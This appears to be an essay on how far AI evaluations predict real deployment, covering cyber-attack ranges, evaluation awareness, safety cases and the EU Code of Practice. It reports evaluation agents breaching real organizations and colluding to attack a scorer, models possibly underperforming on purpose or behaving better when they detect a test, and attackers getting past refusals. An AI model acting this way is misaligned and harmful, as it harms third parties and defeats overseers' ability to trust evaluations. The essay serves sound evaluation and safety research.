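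*Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* (2026) describes many models that led benchmarks but did badly at seemingly related clinical tasks, and others with modest scores that brought real clinical benefits. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues therefore recommend using benchmarks only to pick candidates and requiring other evidence, such as prospective studies, before deployment.

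Benchmarks seem good enough for picking candidates. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared how prediction algorithms rank on different tasks and in two sets of hospital data. The rankings agreed 76% to 92% of the time. The result is preliminary because it covers only two datasets, and a hospital can't tell from a ranking whether the best algorithm is good enough.

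### Simulated network attacks

Raman and colleagues contrast healthcare with "sandboxable" fields such as coding, where testing a system depends less on how people behave. Computer networks are less sandboxable than they look. An evaluator can build one and let a model attack it, but real networks have people defending them.

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

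The following month, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from the earlier version's three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

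Cooling Tower represents an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. When the earlier version failed there in April, the institute warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking such computers, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. An evaluator who looked only at the final result would have judged a skill that the model had hardly had a chance to use.

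The institute lists several ways in which its ranges are easier than real targets:

- Nobody defends the network while the model attacks it.
- The network lacks security tools that real ones often have.
- The model loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm.

The networks are also small, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain. Other features of the tests make the results too low. Performance was still rising when attempts reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. Its separate suite of shorter tasks uses a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens, which the institute says understates what models can do. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

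A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose a model finishes 60% of undefended attacks, and that on a real network each of the 32 steps carries a 2% chance that somebody notices and shuts the attack down. The chance of getting through all 32 is 0.98³², or 52%, so the model would succeed about 31% of the time. If the chance of detection were 10% per step, it would succeed about 2% of the time. Tests on the ranges can't show which figure is closer. Both could also be too low, because a model with information about the alarms might trigger fewer of them.

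### Breaches of real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems during tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

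These breaches show that models can attack real networks as well as simulated ones, but not how often an attack would succeed. News of four breaches would be the same whether agents had reached four organizations or 4,000, but the success rate would be 100% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Failed attempts are also less likely to become known, and the organizations weren't a random sample of companies.

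Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) took part in the attack. Because the agents were in contact, many may have joined for the same reason. The attack is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200, and it would be a mistake to treat 58% as a success rate.

Knowing that a capability can transfer to a new environment, but not how often it does, is enough for some decisions and not for others. A company that wants to know if its own network is safe needs the success rate for networks like its own. An attacker who can try many targets doesn't need a high success rate. With a 2% chance of success against each of 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one breach is about 87%. A government worried about such attackers can therefore act on evidence that transfer is possible. An airline that wants to rely on an agent every day needs evidence that the agent's capability usually transfers.

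METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent in ordinary use would have no scorer to investigate, so the tendency to attack might not carry over even though the ability would.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript was from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. Across 12 models, the AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each closed family scored highest within its family, so models released since may do better.

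Some of this apparent awareness of being tested may come from recognizing writing style. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated Claude Opus 4.5's real conversations the least test-like, and differences in which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A careless choice of transcripts could therefore make a model look more or less aware of being tested than it is. Questions that worked well for one model also sometimes did little better than chance for another, so the researchers picked a separate set for each model.

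A model that can say whether it is being tested when asked may not raise the question by itself. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower bounds on how often the models recognized a test, because a model can recognize one without writing that it has.

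Researchers can instead examine the internal activity of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity in six models, and the classifier distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' ability to tell the two apart grows with their size. In other work that Li and colleagues cite, altering these internal signals changed models' safety-related behaviour, which is better evidence of a real effect than recognition alone.

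Models are still far from perfect at recognizing tests, which limits how well they could exploit this ability. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of tests and 80% of real conversations, and behaves well only when it suspects a test. It would misbehave in a fifth of its tests, so an evaluator who ran many of them would probably notice. At 99% accuracy, it would misbehave in only 1% of tests, and that protection would mostly disappear.

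### Claims about capability and claims about propensity

Evaluation awareness most directly threatens claims about propensity. If an airline's agent refuses improper refunds in what it identifies as a test, the airline learns little about how it will treat customers it identifies as real. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave better in a test because somebody is watching, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

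When a model may know it is being tested, its success at a difficult task is much more reliable evidence than its failure. Knowing that a network is simulated doesn't give a model the skill to complete 32 steps of an attack, although a model could use its knowledge of the test to cheat, for example by attacking the scorer. A model that fails may have underperformed on purpose. Awareness of the test therefore matters more for a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for a finding that it has one.

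This may be why models' awareness of being tested has disrupted alignment testing in particular. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

An evaluator can check whether a model's awareness of being tested changes the result by running the same task with and without the cues that suggest a test. If the agent grants 2% of improper refund requests in the original test and 10% after the evaluator replaces the invented names with realistic ones, the original figure was a poor guide to its behavior in deployment. The task must be well within the model's ability in both versions, because an agent that can't follow the refund policy may break it without any tendency to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that evaluators confuse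 propensity with capability when situations vary in difficulty.

### More realistic tests

The most obvious remedy is to add what the test left out. The AI Security Institute plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. By running the same attack with and without these defences, it can measure how much they reduce the attack's success. Evaluators can use Li and colleagues' method to measure how easily models recognize a benchmark as a test, and to check whether a redesign has made it harder to recognize. But evaluators can add only the obstacles they have thought of, and a test that no model recognizes may still be easier than the real job.

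GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three tiers of testing in NIST's ARIA programme. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red teaming has people try to misuse it, and field testing observes people using it in realistic scenarios. For the airline, model testing could reveal that the agent can't apply the refund policy. Red teaming could reveal that a determined customer can get it to break the policy, and field testing could reveal that ordinary customers don't understand its answers. Running the tests in that order would be sensible, since there is little point in recruiting customers for an agent that fails the first one.

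NIST doesn't treat ARIA as a certification, and field testing in a staged scenario is not the same as testing in live service. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method that each organization uses to design an assessment around its own goals. This should bring tests closer to the target setting, but it may also make results hard to compare between organizations.

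### Limited release and monitoring

An organization can also run a system on live data without letting it affect anyone. After the four health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, they kept calculating the old model's scores in the background. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The airline could have its agent draft replies that nobody sends. This would test the agent on real requests and a real database at little risk, but the airline wouldn't learn how customers react to the replies.

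To learn that, the airline has to release the agent to some customers. A small release can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If the agent handles 300 conversations without one improper refund, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 100 improper refunds a day if it handled 10,000 conversations. The airline should also choose the customers at random, because volunteers may be more patient or better with chatbots than the rest.

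For a dangerous capability, a limited release is a much weaker test because the developer chooses users it trusts, who won't behave like attackers. These users can still provide evidence about real environments if they attack systems with the owners' permission and record every attempt, including failures. The AI Security Institute plans to track how well AI-enabled searches for vulnerabilities and authorized attacks work on real systems. Such records could provide success rates, which are missing from the evidence on the 2026 breaches.

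Monitoring after release measures performance in the target setting, but some failures are hard to see. A hospital that reviews only its sepsis alerts will find false alarms but not missed cases. Even Wong, Currey and colleagues' definition of sepsis covered only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that neither the model nor the doctors recognized would not have counted as a miss. Alerts can also prompt doctors to order those cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers checked for this and found that the rate of recorded sepsis hadn't changed after the new model was introduced.

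The airline would miss errors in the same way if it counted only complaints, since customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received. It could have staff recheck a random sample of the conversations that drew no complaint.

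## Weighing both doubts in a decision

Before releasing, buying or restricting a model, a decision-maker has to combine the two doubts. Probability theory gives the basic rule:

P(usable in the target setting) = P(exists) × P(transfers, if it exists)

Suppose a government agency worries that two models could help attackers break into company networks. The first has failed every test, but the tests were crude. The agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the skill and, if it does, a 50% chance that the skill would work on real networks. The second model has broken into a test network. The agency is 95% sure that this success was genuine, but nobody was defending the network, so the agency sees only a 16% chance that the skill would work on real ones. The overall chance that a model has the skill and that it would work on real networks is about 15% for both (0.30 × 0.50 and 0.95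 × 0.16).

The agency should still investigate the two models differently. Suppose that better elicitation costs $10,000 and would reliably show whether a model has the skill, while a field trial on real networks, with their owners' permission, costs $200,000. For the first model, elicitation has a 70% chance of making the trial unnecessary, so starting with it lowers the expected cost from $200,000 to $70,000 (10,000 + 0.30 × 200,000). For the second model, the same calculation gives $200,000, so elicitation saves nothing and the agency may as well go straight to the trial. If elicitation finds the skill in the first model, the probability that the skill is usable rises from 15% to 50%, and the next step is a field trial.

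The formula assumes that the target setting lies within the limits the evaluator tested. An attacker with a larger token budget might succeed with a model that can't do the task within those limits. The agency then has to add the chance that the capability doesn't exist within the limits multiplied by the chance that it appears outside them. If that second chance is 10%, the first model's total rises from 15% to 22% (0.15 + 0.70 × 0.10).

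### Multiplying guesses

The agency's percentages are guesses, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If the first model's chance of having the skill could be anywhere from 15% to 60%, and its chance of transfer from 25% to 80%, the product could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. That range is too wide if the two errors are unrelated, since both guesses are unlikely to be at their extremes together. But an agency that has underestimated a model in general has probably made both guesses too low.

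The result can also be biased if the two chances depend on each other. Suppose the agency can't tell whether a model is strong or weak and considers both equally likely. A strong model has a 90% chance of having the skill and an 80% chance of transferring it. For a weak model, both chances are 10%. The averages are 50% and 45%, and their product is 22.5%. But the agency should multiply within each case before averaging, which gives 36.5% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). This is higher because a model that has the skill is probably a strong one, so its chance of transfer is 73% rather than the average of 45%.

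Splitting an argument into more steps makes it easier to underestimate a risk by treating the steps as independent. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to about 11%, so an analyst can make almost any danger look remote by listing enough steps. If success at the early steps makes the later ones nearly certain, the later steps should have probabilities close to 1.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, that could help an AI system escape human control. They don't multiply or otherwise combine their judgments into one estimate for loss of control, because no validated model describes how the properties work together. Some may depend on others; for example, a model may have to recognize that it is being tested before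 it can deliberately fail.

Ranges make the guesses more useful. If the agency requires safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 1%, it can act on a range of 4% to 48% without narrowing it. If its limit is 10%, it needs more evidence and can use the range to choose which kind. If it established that the first model's chance of having the skill is 30%, the product would narrow to between 7.5% and 24%. If it instead established that the chance of transfer is 50%, the product would still range from 7.5% to 30%, so elicitation is again the better place to start.

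### Why the burden of proof changes direction

A hospital and a government could both estimate a 15% probability that an AI capability will work in their setting and be right to make opposite decisions. Suppose a diagnostic tool would bring the hospital one unit of benefit if it worked and do four units of harm if it didn't. If p is the probability that the tool works, buying it makes sense only when p × 1 exceeds (1 − p) × 4, which requires p to be above 80%. At 15%, the hospital should wait for better evidence.

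Suppose that, without safeguards, a model with a usable hacking skill would do 100 times as much harm as the safeguards would cost. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, the government should require them whenever the probability of a usable skill is above 1%, so it should require them at 15%. If they would prevent only half the harm, the threshold would be 2%, and the government should still require them.

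Doubt about whether a capability exists and doubt about whether it transfers both lower the product of the two probabilities. For the diagnostic tool, a lower product gives the hospital a reason to wait, so the supplier has to resolve the doubts. For the hacking skill, a developer could cite the same doubts as a reason to release the model freely, so the government needs the developer to show that the capability is missing, won't transfer or is under control. When the probability is a range, the hospital should give most weight to the low end and the government to the high end.

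The burden of proof depends on the stakes, which can differ within a field. Where patients have no doctor, withholding even a mediocre diagnostic tool may lead to deaths. Restricting a model that is good at hacking also hampers people who defend networks. A general-purpose model may face both burdens at once, when a clinic wants to use it for diagnosis and a government fears what it could teach a terrorist about biology.

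### A precautionary rating for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI applied the framework to ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that can carry out multi-step research, operate a browser and run code in a terminal with limited network access.

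OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which is how it defines that level. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. One member of staff said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the decision as a precaution that other developers should copy.

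OpenAI's statement rests mostly on doubt about transfer to users. A model could answer every biology question correctly and still fall short of "High" if novices couldn't turn its answers into laboratory work. The laboratory trial with novices that summer also left that question open. But the statement is also compatible with doubt about what the model knew. Someone deciding what to test next would need to know how large each doubt was, since elicitation would help with doubt about the model's knowledge and a trial would help with doubt about transfer.

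### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra began with doubt about existence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High". A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
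- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI based the statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. While still measuring what the model could do, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. That is somewhat stronger than failing to rule the capability out, which can result from a lack of tests.

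By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three pieces of evidence. The first was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Third, in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser's security restrictions and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

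The unreported flaws are the best evidence that the capability exists, because Astra can't have memorized a public account of them. The expert-led tests are also some evidence of transfer, since they used protected software of the kind the threshold describes. A doubt about transfer remains, because one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much the experts helped, and the first condition requires the model to work without human intervention. The evidence is more than enough to justify adding safeguards, but a company that wanted to rely on Astra to find the flaws in its own systems would still need to test it on them.

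Two days later, OpenAI released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) repeats that Astra meets the Critical threshold, so the company could no longer rely on doubt about the capability, only on its safeguards. The question of transfer then applies to the safeguards too. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, which should stop some of the requests that the model accepts, but real attackers may try methods that the test set doesn't contain.

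### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards can try to show that it couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. This is an inability argument, the simplest kind of safety case. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the harm of an unskilled attacker shutting down a hospital's computers, the argument could run as follows:

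1. The developer has identified every realistic way in which the model could help the attacker cause the harm.
2. Each of them includes a step that the attacker can't complete unless the model supplies the skill, such as writing an exploit.
3. A model that could supply this skill in a real attack would also pass the developer's test for it.
4. The model failed the test, even though the developer tried at least as hard to elicit the skill as an attacker could.
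5. Nothing likely to happen while the model is in use, such as the arrival of a better scaffold, will give it the skill.

If all five are true, the model can't enable this attacker to cause the harm.

The fourth premise is open to doubt about whether the capability exists, because the model may have failed on purpose or because it lacked a tool. The other premises concern transfer. The first two can be false if the developer tested for the wrong attack or misjudged what attackers can do alone, and the fifth can be false if conditions change after the test.

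The third premise reverses the usual inference about transfer. If an agent succeeds in a test, an airline infers that it will succeed with customers, so the airline worries about tests that are too easy. The developer infers from a model's failure in a test that it will fail in a real attack, so an easy test strengthens the argument. A model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one. But the test must not be harder than reality in any way that matters. In one simulated attack, for example, the office network kept Claude Mythos Preview from reaching the industrial computers, but it wouldn't have stopped an attacker who already had access to them. A test without human help may also be too hard, since a model that fails alone may succeed when somebody corrects one small mistake.

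If the developer is 95% sure of each of five independent premises, there is a 23% chance that at least one is false. This is not the chance of harm, because the model may be harmless even if a premise is false. To keep the chance of a false premise at or below 1%, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each one, and few of today's tests could justify that much confidence.

### When precaution can stop

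One objection to precaution under doubt is that it never ends. A model can fail every test and still have the capability, so some doubt always remains, and a developer that restricts a model whenever it has doubts will have to restrict every later model too. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model "High" in biology and chemistry with nearly the same explanation it had given for ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence.

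Uuk and colleagues concede that societies would exhaust their resources if they tried to prevent every imaginable risk. They would instead set priorities by how severe a risk is, how plausible the evidence makes it and whether workable safeguards exist. They see weak evidence of a catastrophic risk as a reason to gather better evidence, for example from independent assessments and incident reports. This approach limits which risks receive attention, but it doesn't settle when to stop gathering evidence. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers may never be able to get strong real-world evidence about the most dangerous properties responsibly, so the search could go on indefinitely.

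A better reply is to decide in advance what would end the precaution. Suppose the agency will lift its restrictions on the first model once the probability of a usable skill falls below 1%. Its initial estimates are a 30% chance that the skill exists and a 50% chance that it would transfer. If a capable model fails each new test 40% of the time and an incapable one always fails, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.5% after four independent failures, so the agency could then lift the restrictions.

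The calculation also shows that a stopping rule can be impossible to meet. If there is a 30% chance that every test lacks the same essential tool, the probability of a usable skill can't fall below about 5.7%, however often the agency repeats the tests. The rule should therefore require varied tests as well as a certain number of failures. This wouldn't help with the second model, because the agency is already 95% sure of its skill. The agency could lift restrictions on that model only after tests on defended networks, or once the networks were safer.

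The kind of doubt also affects how long the precaution lasts. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating for Astra, because a few clear successes could be enough to decide the rating. Doubt about what novices could do with a model takes much longer to resolve, and newer models may be released before a trial's results are ready. If every new model requires a new trial, no trial can end the precaution. A developer could avoid this by stating in advance how much better a new model must be before an earlier trial stops counting.

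The more a precaution burdens users, the more it needs a clear end. OpenAI still released ChatGPT agent, so most users lost little from its open-ended precaution. A clear end matters more for Astra, because OpenAI expects its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has written both doubts into its rules for the most capable models. The European Commission describes the code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the official text, the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, recognize the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. They also recognize that scrutiny should be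 proportionate to the risk.

Signatories to the code must ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A 2024 proposal by Paskov and colleagues contained the same three requirements and a fourth, portability. The code's glossary, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines internal validity as results being as accurate as science allows, while external validity requires only that an evaluation be calibrated well enough for its results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.

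The glossary gives eleven examples of how to demonstrate internal validity, such as using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and reading the logs. It gives only three for external validity: documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. A developer could document a large difference without reducing it. The rules on elicitation go further, because signatories must match the tools and scaffold they expect people to use with the model, as well as the efforts of likely misusers. The code also describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

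The code requires signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after the test, and safeguards that people might get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. The code does not specify the size of the margin. A developer might, for example, define a risk level as 50% success on a hacking test. If better elicitation had typically added 15 points to earlier models' scores, the developer could treat 35% as reaching that level. This margin covers only doubt about whether the capability exists, and the developer would need a further allowance for attackers with more resources than the test provided.

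The code also permits a comparative form of the inability argument. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if its benchmark scores are no higher, it creates no materially different risk scenario and there is no other known reason to expect more risk. This saves work, but the comparison is reliable only if the benchmarks cover the way people will use the model. Two models with equal scores on written questions may differ greatly in what they can do once they have tools.

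### Grading the evidence on loss of control

The code describes for developers what good evidence should look like, but it has no scale for grading a study. Uuk and colleagues built one for research on loss of control. They made 25 assessments of 19 studies, since some studies covered more than one property. Three raters scored each for construct validity (whether it measured the right thing), content validity (whether it covered all of the thing) and external validity. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority score was final.

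Fixed rules turned the scores into a judgment about each study:

| Scores on the three kinds of validity | Study supports the property | Study counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable, none insufficient | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly caution, none insufficient | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any insufficient | Speculative | Speculative |

They then combined the studies of each property and rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including strategic deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers score it. They rated autonomous replication speculative because its two studies disagreed, and situational awareness weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean the danger is unlikely.

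No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. The score was "caution" in 24 of the 25 assessments, so it barely distinguished better studies from worse ones. It also combines the two doubts, because the raters considered weak elicitation and unrealistic conditions together. Someone who sees only "caution" can't tell whether to improve the prompts or the setting.

The rules also allow a strong judgment despite doubt about transfer. One study, which found that models performed badly on tests of situational awareness, received the label "highly implausible" with reasonable scores for the first two kinds of validity and only "caution" for the third, which concerns transfer. The rules should not be this lenient about a dangerous capability, because a developer could cite the label as evidence that a model is safe in conditions that nobody tested. The property as a whole received the weaker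 label because other studies disagreed.

The raters were unanimous on 60% of the scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one common measure that corrects for chance gave only 0.24, while another, better suited to lopsided ratings, gave 0.67. Stricter or more generous scoring would change many of the labels, and for situational awareness it could reverse the direction. The models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues have since found that newer models are fairly good at telling tests from real use, which is one part of situational awareness.

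### Evaluation Cards

Grading of this kind requires studies that report how they got their results, but many benchmark scores come with very little information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that gathers the public information about each score into one record. The system is separate from the card of the same name that Jo and Wilson propose. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

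Each record identifies a score at five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a particular subset and scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Readers can then see how narrow the evidence is for the model's mathematical ability in general. The record also notes missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the score and whether other reports conflict with it.

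Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Without the missing details, readers can't tell whether such a difference comes from the model, the settings or a mistake, though the scores may still be correct.

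The three sets of rules would treat Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench differently. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to address the suspected contamination, as OpenAI did with its newer test, and document how the benchmark differs from a real attack. A rater who adapted Uuk and colleagues' scale to hacking would probably mark the original score down for construct validity, because memorization could explain it, and rate the newer test higher. An Evaluation Card would show that OpenAI had reported the score itself, which settings were missing and whether anyone else had repeated the test, but would leave readers to judge how far the score applies to a real attack.
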